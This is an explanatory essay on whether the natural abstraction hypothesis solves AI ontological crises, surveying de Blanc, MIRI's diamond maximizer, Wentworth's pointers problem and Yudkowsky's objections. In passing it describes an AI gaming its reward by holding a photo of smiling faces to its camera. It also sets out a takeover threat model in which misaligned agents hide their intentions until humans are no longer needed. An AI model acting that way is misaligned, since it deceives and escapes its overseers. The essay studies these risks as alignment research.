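# Does the natural abstraction hypothesis solve the problem of ontological crises?

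## What an ontological crisis is, and what a solution must do

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its latest model of the world no longer contains. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence, but it fits people too. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research appears, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. The person's old aims may no longer make sense, and they have to rebuild their preferences. People manage this somehow, but nobody has written down a general procedure that would let a machine do it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, put the search for one on its research agenda under the name "ontology identification". One proposed answer is researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim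 that many kinds of mind in the same world converge on approximately the same concepts. Whether that helps depends on exactly what a solution must do, which is easier to see in small worked cases than in the definition.

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal. The standard way to represent a goal is a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. To do that, it needs a model of the world, and the things and variables in that model are the agent's ontology. An observable is a variable that the agent can measure, such as the outcome of a coin toss, and different agents can compare their predictions about it. A latent variable, or latent, such as the coin's bias, explains the observables but is not observed directly. Most goals that people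 care about concern latents. For example, a camera in a hospital ward provides pixels, and a model has to infer the patient's health from them.

Some of the arguments also use entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable's value. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a flip that always lands heads has none. The KL divergence of one probability distribution from another measures their disagreement as the average extra penalty for predicting with the second when the first is true. It is zero only when the two agree.

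### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), written at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), set out the problem. De Blanc starts with an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is defined in terms of atoms. If the agent's physics is then replaced with quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer fundamental, and the new model may contain no variable for them. In that case, the goal is undefined in every state the agent can represent.

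Defining the goal over observables alone would avoid the crisis, since a better theory of physics doesn't change the format of a camera's output. De Blanc rejects this option because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want, and an agent may seek to manipulate the proxy. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares of MIRI describes an agent that receives reward only when its video input shows smiling human faces. If capable, it would very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. The goal therefore has to refer to the world itself, so any revision of the agent's model of the world can disrupt it.

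De Blanc's method works on deliberately small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent takes an action. The action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, which in turn determines the probabilities of each sensor reading. A table of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x and a single table of sensor probabilities A fully specify a model. The agent begins with a model O₀, and a programmer who understands O₀ has defined a utility function U on its states. Later the agent comes to regard another model, O₁, as more accurate, but U is not defined on any of O₁'s states.

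The repair is a map φ from the states of O₁ back to the states of O₀. The agent evaluates a new state by translating it into the old model and looking up the utility there, so the new goal is the composition U∘φ. Because a new state may have no exact counterpart, φ returns a probability distribution over old states. The utility of the new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

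Everything now depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, never on how anyone has labelled the states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the labels, φ should be the relabelling that turns one into the other, and if they are nearly isomorphic φ should nearly be such a relabelling. To make this something a computer can search for, he adds a second map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones (he admits that the name is fanciful, since it need not be a true inverse) and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the result of action x, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly:

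φ⁻¹ ∘ T₀ˣ ∘ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same must hold with the models swapped. After translation, the models must also give similar sensor readings, so A₀∘φ must be close to A₁ and A₁∘φ⁻¹ must be close to A₀. De Blanc measures these mismatches by KL divergence, adds them up, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In his test case, an agent at first believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple hill-climbing search (which starts from random values and keeps any small change that improves the score) found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave the maps summarised here. The last column is the chance that a square returns to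 itself when mapped into the old model and back.

| Square in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Utility under U∘φ | Chance of returning as itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | square 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | square 2 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 (middle) | square 2 (0.503) or square 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | square 3 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | square 4 | 1 | 1 |

The goal carries over, with utility 1 for the new right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would have wanted. The middle square is harder to map because it is two steps from both ends, and no square in the old corridor is. The search splits it almost evenly between the two old squares that are each two steps from one end. De Blanc remarks that the round trip nearly recovers the initial information. That is fair for the ends but overstated for the middle square, which is more likely to come back as one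 of its neighbours than as itself. The mapping also makes simulation less accurate. A step right from new square 2 leads to square 3, but simulating it through the old model gives square 3 a probability of only 0.283 and square 4 a probability of 0.715, because the old corridor is too short to hold the extra step.

The result is also clean partly because of the choice of goal. The right end has its own sensor reading, and any map that sent it elsewhere would be heavily penalized for mispredicting that reading. Standing at the right end is a goal about the world, but it happens to coincide with an observable. If the goal had been the second square from the left, which has no reading of its own, the same φ would assign full utility to new square 2 and about half to the middle square. It is not obvious that someone who wanted new square 2 would also have wanted the middle square.

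A further limitation is that the method searches for φ without using U. In the four-square corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square, so a programmer with either goal would have written the same utility function. In the five-square corridor they are different squares. De Blanc considers the second reading, in which the agent should perhaps stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected, and thinks it stretches plausibility. That seems right for a corridor, but the judgment depends on a guess about what the programmer wanted, which can't be obtained by comparing the structure of the two models.

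De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it covers only one class of models and becomes intractable for large ones. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, or an agent that gets new sensors. He also proposed finding out how people reinterpret their values in a new ontology, since anyone building machines to serve human values would need to know this.

### The diamond maximizer

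De Blanc's programmer can read the model in which the goal is first stated. This makes the problem much easier, and MIRI's later work doesn't assume it. In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to identify the ontology of a goal inside a world model of any format, and which types of world model allow this at all. Locating atoms in a program that models quantum physics, they observe, is very different from locating them in one that models atomic physics.

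The fullest treatment is *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Its running example is a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote the companion entry, *Diamond maximizer* (April 2015). He chose diamond because the goal looks precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and counting them requires no theory of human happiness. The machine may also have unlimited computing power. If the problem is still hard under these conditions, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason.

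Programmers trying to give an agent a goal about diamond can face two problems. They may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since there could be something beneath protons and quarks, or they may know what diamond is but not where the agent's model represents it. LessWrong's *ontology identification*, a tutorial that accompanies the Arbital entry, describes the first problem as attaching a goal to an unknown territory and the second as attaching it to an unknown map.

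The problem of the unknown map is most severe in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and output predictions of its sensor readings and rewards. It gives simpler programs more weight, discards those that mispredict, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose someone wants AIXI to maximise diamond instead of reward. They can read each program's predictions, because these have the same format as the sensor readings, but they have no general rule for getting from the inside of an arbitrary program to a count of carbon atoms. This is true even though a program that predicts perfectly might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world. Arbital's extreme case is a program that simulates a whole universe, locates an advanced civilisation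 inside it, and induces that civilisation to predict AIXI's next input. To work out the amount of diamond from that program, someone would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, which might not include a record of the amount.

One response is to restrict the hypotheses the agent can consider. Imagine that programmers around 1900, who know about atoms but not nuclei, build a variant called AIXI-atomic. It considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, all represented in one fixed format, where the number 6 marks a carbon atom and is followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose list consists of exactly four other 6s. This removes the map problem. But then the agent finds evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, which none of its simulated universes contain. Because it can't give up on atoms, the simplest hypothesis that still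 fits the data is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the webcam. AIXI-atomic would then act to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer. We can't predict what behaviour this would produce, and it would not obviously include making diamonds in our universe.

A more open-minded agent does no better if its utility function stays the same. Let it consider nuclear universes too, and let the counter return zero whenever it finds no 6s. After the experiments the agent rightly puts almost all its probability, say 1 − ε, on universes without fundamental carbon atoms. If V(a) is the diamond that action a would yield in the remaining universes, the expected utility of a is

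(1 − ε) · 0 + ε · V(a)

and the ranking of actions depends on V alone, however small ε becomes. This agent has the right physics and could predict any experiment. All its choices nonetheless serve the sliver of probability in which its physics is wrong.

By common sense, an agent that counts carbon atoms should, on learning that each one is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, go on counting those. Arbital calls the problem of making an agent do this the utility rebinding problem, and according to its entry, no candidate formula for it existed.

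An ontological crisis can happen without a revolution in physics. A realistic agent would keep what Arbital calls a multi-level map, with wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering, instead of simulating things atom by atom. It would know in principle how the levels relate but rarely work out the details, and it would revise the map whenever it found a more efficient way to compute with it. The LessWrong tutorial describes a hypothetical programmer who finds the "carbon" part of a model by showing graphite, buckytubes and a diamond to the webcam and watching what activates. The model then reorganises itself for efficiency, and the programmer has to search again. An agent would probably discover the best way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what diamonds are, so the problem would arise early.

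A commenter on the Arbital entry argued that the difficulty is an artefact of an example so simple that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and point at the diamond, which would not work in any realistic case. The commenter argued that a machine that has learned what a programmer is, from language and perception, can use the same learning process under a new physical theory, and its beliefs about what the word refers to will shift along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter still granted that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but thought diamonds a strange way to attack it.

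This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic as a forecast. It has less force against the version of the problem in Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), which concerns a system that learns its goal from labelled examples. Programmers with an atomic model of physics label possible outcomes by how much diamond they contain, and a tool written for that model picks out the atoms. When the system moves to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no atoms, leaving the system indifferent between all outcomes it considers likely. Soares suggests much the same remedy as the commenter, which is for the system to reinterpret its training data using the better model and reattach the value labels. He considers this promising but says that formalising it would take new ideas, in particular a better understanding of how to build multi-level models from sense data. The two sides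 differ mainly over how much of this reinterpretation would happen through ordinary learning, without being specially designed. Neither claims that learning determines what the system should value when several things in the better model fit the old examples equally well.

### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

That last difficulty appears even with diamonds. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds and weighs a little more. A diamond maximizer built before the discovery of neutrons would have had no way to distinguish the two. After the discovery, it would have to either count carbon-14 or not, and its old goal wouldn't determine which. Yudkowsky's definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but the programmers of 1900 could not have written that clause because they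 didn't know about neutrons.

With carbon, the choice looks arbitrary and nobody minds. Arbital's parallel case is the chimpanzee. Someone who has met only adult humans and rocks can easily sort the world into persons and non-persons. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that a chimpanzee has many of them, including empathy and the ability to plan towards a goal, but has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Knowing everything about a chimpanzee's brain would not settle whether it is a person, in the sense of how much one ought to care about it. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has answered that question, perhaps without noticing, because the new definition will either include chimpanzees or exclude them.

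Translating a goal can therefore involve a moral decision. In the corridor, the method gave the middle square roughly half of each neighbour's utility, which was harmless. Giving the chimpanzee half-credit would be a substantive ethical position, and it would be odd to adopt it because a hill-climbing search stopped there. The agent could instead ask its programmers whenever a case is unclear, which Arbital prefers to averaging over the possible readings. But the agent has to know who its programmers are. If its definition of a programmer also refers to carbon atoms, the crisis that led it to ask may also leave it unable to identify them.

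### Four requirements

Arbital sketches one approach that shows what a full solution would have to contain. If people understood the language of the agent's model well enough to guess what carbon would look like in it, they could write a program that searches the model for things with six parts of one kind and six of another, joined to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The program runs again whenever the model changes. The scheme works if the program finds diamond every time and the agent acts to increase whatever the program finds.

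That sketch and the entry's discussion of chimpanzees together yield four requirements. The division into four is new to this report; in Arbital and MIRI's papers, the pieces mostly go under the single heading of ontology identification.

The first task is *finding* the concept that the goal is about in a model whose format nobody fixed in advance. AIXI is the clearest example of failure at this task. De Blanc's method does not attempt it for the original goal, because the programmer writes the first model by hand and knows what every state in it means.

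*Rebinding* means keeping track of a concept when the model changes. De Blanc's φ is an attempt to do this. AIXI-atomic passes the test of finding by construction but fails the test of rebinding. A method can have either ability without the other, so an argument that minds share concepts at any one time would not by itself show that an agent's goal stays attached to a concept when the agent's model changes.

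There are also *edge cases*, borderline instances that the new model reveals and the old goal didn't cover. Arbital suggests separating these from the formal part of the problem by asking how one would redefine carbon if there were only one isotope. That seems a sensible way to make progress on rebinding, but it leaves open how many of the cases that matter are borderline. For a goal such as "protect persons", a great many could be.

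The last is *aiming*, which means making the agent pursue the concept it has found. Finding the concept does not guarantee this. Arbital interprets the despair that some people feel on learning that everything consists of atoms as a failure of roughly this kind. Their feelings evolved to respond to the brain's built-in representation of other people, so a description of the same friends and relatives in terms of particles does not trigger them. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares notes that people who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that they should give up contraceptives. Similarly, a machine could work out exactly which nuclei its makers meant by carbon and have no motive to act on it, unless they had built it so that the discovery changed what it pursued.

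## The case that shared concepts answer the problem

The diamond maximizer can fail if its model of the world contains nothing recognisable as carbon. John Wentworth expects failures of that kind to be rare. In his view, trees, people and water bottles are patterns that are useful for any good predictor in our world to represent, so a machine that learns to predict well will develop concepts for them even if nobody designs it to. He also asks a question about human values that is another form of ontology identification.

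### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures of other worlds show mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people object only to genocides that make the news.

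This AI optimises the person's estimate of how good each world is. The obvious fix is to have it optimise how good the world really is by the person's values. But suppose the person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do.

Wentworth makes this more precise by modelling a human as a textbook agent. The agent has a causal model, a network in which arrows run from causes to effects. It chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility u(X), where X stands for variables in that model. Most of these variables are latents, such as trees, cars and other people, and the agent never needs to compute most of them. People can value the happiness of a stranger they will never meet or think about, because to choose well they only need to know how u changes with the things their own actions affect. For the same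 reason, no one can infer from their behaviour how much they value that stranger's happiness.

On this account, human values are a function of latent variables in human models. They can't be a function of observables, for the reason Soares gave with the photograph of smiling faces. People don't define their values over raw physical states either, since they had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latents in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Without an answer, an AI trying to help must either adopt the human's model, inheriting its errors and predicting badly, or keep its own better model, where the latents that human values depend on may not exist.

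This is de Blanc's problem with the human's model in place of O₀ and the AI's in place of O₁, and Wentworth is looking for the map φ. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, reads him in much the same way. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski separates several problems that readers had confused and concludes that Wentworth is mainly describing an "ontology mismatch", meaning that even someone who had extracted human values exactly couldn't simply give them to an AI that describes the world in other terms. Wentworth's version is harder than de Blanc's in one respect, because nobody can read a human's world model as de Blanc's programmer could read O₀. The AI can only infer it from people's behaviour, their unreliable introspection, and perhaps their brains.

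Some latents probably have no counterpart, and Wentworth puts ghosts and perpetual motion machines in this group. He thinks trees are different because the same pattern recurs all over the Earth, and anyone who has examined one tree can predict a good deal about the next. An alien with a radically different model of the world could notice this too, because the pattern has predictive power for any observer.

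Demski's example of depression lies somewhere between ghosts and trees. People talk about depression as a single hidden cause of various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI might model all these links in detail and have no variable for depression. It shouldn't settle for convincing people that they are cured, and it would do worse if it discarded what it knows and used the cruder human model. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good one always exists. He would prefer an AI to use whatever model people have reason to believe tracks what they care about, much as a patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgment of their depression over their own. The natural abstraction hypothesis is in effect a conjecture that most of what people value resembles trees.

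### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth defines an abstraction as a summary of part of the world that keeps only the information relevant to things far away. The natural abstraction hypothesis consists of three claims about these summaries. The first, *abstractability*, is that most physical systems have them and that they are far shorter than a full description of the system. The second, *convergence*, is that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same ones. The third, *human-compatibility*, is that they are mostly the concepts people already think and talk with.

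A human goal needs all of these to refer to something in a machine's model. If the world had no short summaries, minds would have little to share beyond the raw details. If it had many equally good sets of summaries, each mind might settle on a different one. Machines could also converge perfectly on concepts that people lack, which wouldn't help a programmer trying to describe diamonds.

The hypothesis doesn't require every mind to already hold every concept. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would soon form one if they moved somewhere cold. It is less clear how different the minds can be. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan asked which class of agents the hypothesis covers. Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not yet address the question.

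### Information that survives a distance

The case for abstractability comes mostly from physics. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box, which he uses again in *The Plan* (2025), an update to his yearly statement of research strategy. Even a superintelligence would start with a little uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, and each collision would multiply that uncertainty until what it knew about individual molecules was useless for prediction. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, these quantities are all that helps anyone predict how the gas will move. This is true for humans, aliens and machines, because it is a fact about the gas.

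Solid objects also have short summaries. A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but as Wentworth points out on AXRP, six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Someone who wants to pick it up and move it needs to know very little else.

Here, something is "far away" from the bottle if many nested boundaries separate the two. Whatever is inside can affect the outside only by passing through each boundary in turn, and noise wipes out any information that isn't almost perfectly conserved. Filan objected that a house might beam *The Simpsons* out of one directional antenna and its occupants' heart rates out of another, so that observers on different sides receive different information. Wentworth agreed that different directions can yield different abstractions, and treated each signal as an abstraction local to the region it reaches. That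 reply seems reasonable, but it means that whether two minds agree depends on the signals they receive as well as on how the world is arranged.

The same physics would explain why goals tend to concern abstractions. An agent can change something far away only through information that is not lost along the way. People do care about windows and trees, and hardly ever about a particular fluctuation in a quantum field. A machine that could identify the abstractions would have far fewer candidates for human values to consider, because it could ignore nearly all possible utility functions over quantum fields.

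In slides on the Topos Institute's website, Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does unless short summaries were often available. An experimenter controls a handful of variables, ignores countless others and still gets the same result next time. This would be very surprising if every detail of a system mattered at a distance.

All this supports abstractability better than it supports convergence. Knowing what information survives doesn't tell us the form in which a mind will store it, and Wentworth lists the choice of representation among his unsolved problems in *The Plan*. The form matters a great deal for a goal, because a utility function has to take some particular variable as input, and two models could carry the same information but divide it among their variables quite differently.

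### How children learn words

The evidence for convergence has to come from minds, and Wentworth draws some of it from young children. A child who hears the word "apple" while looking at one or two apples can usually go on to recognise others. Compare a learner that starts with no idea what sort of thing words refer to. Suppose it sees images of a million bits each. The number of possible images is 2 to the power of a million, which we can call N. A classifier for "apple" answers yes or no for every possible image, so there are 2ᴺ possible classifiers. Each labelled picture eliminates half of those that remain, namely the ones that get that picture wrong. To reach a single classifier, the learner would need N labelled pictures, one for every image that could exist. (Wentworth talks about a one-megabyte image, which has eight million bits and would make the numbers far worse.)

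Children must therefore come to the word with a fairly short list of candidates. They have already sorted much of what they see into categories such as apples, and they need the examples only to learn which category the word names. If the system in Soares's version of the diamond problem had a list as short as a child's, and the right concept was on it, a few labelled examples might be enough to find it.

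The counting argument proves that children have some prior preference among classifiers, but it doesn't establish where that preference comes from. It could reflect the structure of the world, as Wentworth thinks, or the structure of the human brain. Observing children can't settle which, because they all have human brains. Filan mentioned that neural networks can memorise random labels for random images, but take longer to do this than to learn from real images. This helps a little, because it shows that brains aren't alone in finding real-world regularities easier to learn, but it doesn't show that networks and brains settle on the same concepts.

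Wentworth also grants that good performance alone wouldn't force a mind to use recognisable concepts. A mind could encrypt its inputs, work on data that looks like noise and decrypt the results. He expects evolution and training to avoid such designs because they favour solutions that still work after small changes to the data or to the system's own parameters. This mechanism for convergence is plausible, but it remains a conjecture about how selection works, and the speed of word learning does little to test it.

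### Why all the crabs?

Another objection is that concepts are subjective, so there is no reason to expect a machine to share ours. Wentworth accepts the premise in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* (2023). The title refers to crab-like animals, which have evolved many times. A naturalist who knew only that they looked alike would guess that they shared a crab-like ancestor. But they come from separate lineages, so their differences are easy to understand, and the puzzle is why they look so similar.

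He thinks the same about concepts. They exist in minds, and cultures sometimes divide up the world differently. Polynesian navigators, for example, had their own way of thinking about the stars. But if all minds make their own concepts, we need to explain why they agree so much. People agree that humans are agents and rocks are not, and that a die comes up two about a sixth of the time. A purely subjective view of probability allows someone to think that the sun is less likely to rise tomorrow because it has risen so often before, yet people don't converge on that belief. Even ordinary conversation requires a speaker and a listener to have settled on nearly the same concepts.

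Wentworth only sketches an answer, which is that some structures in the world are useful to recognise for many different goals. A commenter on the post suggested a more specific mechanism. Storing and changing information uses energy, so selection favours minds that compress information, and grouping similar things under one concept is a form of compression. This pressure would apply to both brains and computers.

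The analogy gives Wentworth only limited support, because the separate lineages that became crabs were all decapod crustaceans, which already had ten legs and a hard shell. Human cultures have even more in common. Agreement among them fits the hypothesis, but we would expect much of it anyway from a single species with one kind of brain. Another commenter tried to imagine a mind with concepts for seeing an orange, picking a fruit, carrying food and eating an orange, but none for an orange as an object. It isn't clear that such a mind would predict any worse than ours, and someone who wanted it to care about oranges would have no single variable to point to. The commenter wasn't sure the thought experiment was worth pursuing, but it shows the kind of mind that convergence would have to rule out.

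Wentworth adds that convergence is an empirical question and could be weak for particular concepts. He suspects it is weak for "consciousness", because people use the word for many different things, and says the same is plausible for "human values". This is awkward for his hope of aligning AI with human values, but less damaging than it sounds. As the pointers problem is framed, the machine has to share the inputs to a person's values, such as people and trees. Two people can weigh these inputs very differently, and a machine that has them could in principle represent either set of weights.

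### If the hypothesis fails, and if it holds

Wentworth sets out how much he thinks depends on the hypothesis in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). A "delta", in his usage, is a small difference between two people's models of the world that accounts for most of their larger disagreements. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction, and that this explains most of the places where their views on AI diverge. To see what Yudkowsky's world would look like, he supposes that the hypothesis fails so badly that human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's model at all. Then the argument goes roughly as follows:

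1. Someone builds agents that pursue goals with far more than human ability. People have almost no bargaining power against them, so human interests count only to the extent that the agents' goals include them.
2. No agent can fully share human values, because its model can't express them. It can't reliably follow instructions either, since the words in an instruction have no faithful counterpart in the model.
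3. An agent that wants to keep humans around will keep whatever fits its own concept of "human". If something cheaper fits that concept, it replaces us, even if we wouldn't call the replacement human.
4. Interpretability, the attempt to read what is going on inside a trained network, produces at best rough correlations that break down in new situations.
5. The agents' concepts become stranger as their abilities grow. Once one of them exerts enough force on the world for the mistranslation to matter, humanity dies.
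6. The agents can work all this out for themselves. They know that their goals will come apart from ours, which gives them a reason to hide their intentions until they no longer need us.

Wentworth sees no technical hope in this scenario except possibly corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. That might be such a natural concept that even a very alien mind would have it. Otherwise, he considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He acknowledges that he exaggerated the mismatch to keep the argument short. He thinks it more realistic to expect that a faithful translation exists but is very long in the AI's terms, so instilling it would require very high precision.

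If the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts have a faithful translation of manageable length, and shared values, instruction-following, corrigibility and reliable interpretability all become possible again. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to doubt the hypothesis at perhaps 10–20%.

The remaining 80–90% covers worlds in which the technical options exist, but even there they might all fail. Yudkowsky replied that more of the disagreement is probably about whether anyone can aim an AI by training it, and Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary machine-learning training to do that reliably either.

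He had drawn a similar distinction in *Alignment By Default* (2020). There he argued that any model good enough at predicting the world must have a model of human values embedded in it, because humans are part of what it predicts. The main problem is then to find the embedding. Even so, he gave only about a 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned "by default", with developers carrying on as they were and no breakthrough in alignment. This doesn't contradict his later confidence in the hypothesis, because someone can think it very likely that machines will share our concepts but unlikely that they will pursue them without much more work.

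### Which requirements Wentworth claims to meet

In *The Plan*, Wentworth proposes to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably. He would then look through those concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's own planning process towards it, a step he calls retargeting the search.

Wentworth addresses the *finding* requirement most directly, and he claims to meet only part of it. The hypothesis gives programmers a reason to believe that there is a concept to find. He regards natural latents, his mathematical conditions for when a latent should translate between models, as a major step, with more work to do. He considers it a wide open question how a trained network represents the structure of its environment, which a programmer would need to know to locate "diamond" inside one. The hypothesis also offers little help with AIXI, because Wentworth's argument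 concerns minds shaped by selection in our world, whereas Arbital's AIXI considers every program that predicts correctly, however strangely it works inside.

He has a better claim to have solved *rebinding*, although it follows more from the hypothesis than from the plan. An agent before and after a change of model is much like two minds in the same world. If different minds converge on the same concepts, the earlier and later versions of one agent should too, and the goal can move to the matching concept. When a diamond maximizer learns about nuclei, diamonds are just as hard and transparent as before, so grouping them together still improves the model's predictions.

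This works only if the old concept picked out a real pattern. Demski develops the ghost example to show what happens otherwise. He imagines people who justify honesty, diligence and loyalty to family by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep the values and drop the explanation, give up everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which values they would have come to anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, and the old and new models share no concept of a ghost's happiness that could guide them.

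Wentworth doesn't claim to settle edge cases. Two minds could have approximately the same concept of a person and agree about every ordinary person, yet disagree about whether chimpanzees are persons. If there happened to be a sharp natural boundary between persons and other animals, both minds might find it, but that wouldn't be a reason to care only about those on one side.

He has a proposal for *aiming* but no finished method. When asked in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* where his hopes lie if not in training, he gave retargeting the search as an example but declined to rely on it alone. His median expectation was that the systems that matter would require about one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer (the design behind current language models), so nobody yet knew what they would look like inside.

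## The case that the hypothesis assumes the hard part away

MIRI's researchers object that a shared concept is only a starting point for ontology identification, and they doubt that people and machines will share the concepts that matter most. Other critics object that the concepts a mind uses depend on its goals, senses and resources as well as on the world. These objections are independent, since someone could be sure that every mind has a concept of diamond without knowing how to attach a goal to it, or could think attaching the goal is easy but doubt that every mind will have the concept.

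### Category #803,844

The Arbital entry on ontology identification first discusses AIXI, whose hypotheses can be any program, and then an agent that has to write its hypotheses in a rich causal language, with objects, causes and categories of similar things. The simplest hypothesis that fits this second agent's observations might already contain a category for diamond, which the entry calls Category #803,844. The entry supposes that programmers know where to find the list of categories.

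This is close to the situation Wentworth predicts, but the entry doesn't treat it as a solution, because the goal must still be connected to the category. Candidate methods for doing this include searching the model for diamond's structure, asking the programmers, and making the agent care about whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

These are all only sketches. Pictures of diamonds have many causes, including cameras, photographers and pieces of cut glass. The entry also mentions a stranger difficulty, which it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI that can model distant superintelligences must consider that one of them may be simulating AIs exactly like it. If the AI can't tell itself apart from those simulations, the superintelligence can make anything it likes the most probable cause of the AI's pictures.

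On this reading, Wentworth has argued for a premise that Arbital had already granted for the sake of argument, and the open problem was what to do once it was granted. He has arguably not established the whole premise either. The programmers in Arbital's example can find the list of categories because people designed the language, but a trained network has no numbered list.

This seems right as an account of what remains to be done, but it is a bit harsh on Wentworth, because the entry only expresses a hope that a suitable language exists. By the entry's own standard, it would be major progress just to describe, in theory, a way to assign probabilities to models that have at least two levels and can switch between them. A good argument that capable predictors end up with a diamond category, whatever language they use internally, would be very valuable by comparison.

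If true, the hypothesis would also make the connecting easier, because a few labelled examples can pick out a concept from a short list, as they do for a child learning the word "apple". If each example halved the candidates, about twenty would be enough for a list of a million. But an example can only separate two categories if it belongs to one and not the other. If every stone the programmers show the machine came out of a mine, then "diamond" and "diamond from a mine" will both still fit after a thousand examples. A short list of candidates makes *finding* much easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the examples pick out the intended concept, and it doesn't make *aiming* any easier.

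### How alien would the concepts be?

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the AI's concepts won't match ours in the first place. In item 33 of MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone, first published in 2022, he calls the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He argues that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, partly because its numbers are hard to read, but also because the thoughts behind them would very likely not translate well into human ones. Wentworth quotes this item in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* as the clearest sign that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstraction.

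Yudkowsky's reply, posted a day later in June 2024, is milder and more specific. He expects the overlap between human and machine concepts to depend on what the concepts are for:

- *Predicting the natural world.* He expects noticeable overlap here, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI.
- *Affordances and actions*, meaning what an agent can do with things. He expects less overlap as concepts become more tied to these.
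- *Reflective concepts*, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. He expects much larger differences here.

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. But Yudkowsky allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough for a mapping to exist.

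It is unclear whether he had changed his mind. He didn't present the comment as a change, and MIRI's edition of the list, last updated in May 2025, keeps the original wording. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a mind with recognisable thoughts about electrons contains at least something that translates well.

Another commenter gave a reason to doubt the extreme version. An agent whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't learn from our science, because it wouldn't know what the variables in our equations referred to. It would have to rediscover physics through experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. So an AI too alien to have any concept of diamond would, at least for a while, also be much less capable than people fear. This is a decent argument against total alienness but a weak one against the 2024 version, since a machine could learn all of physics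 from textbooks without finding the same textbooks easy that we do.

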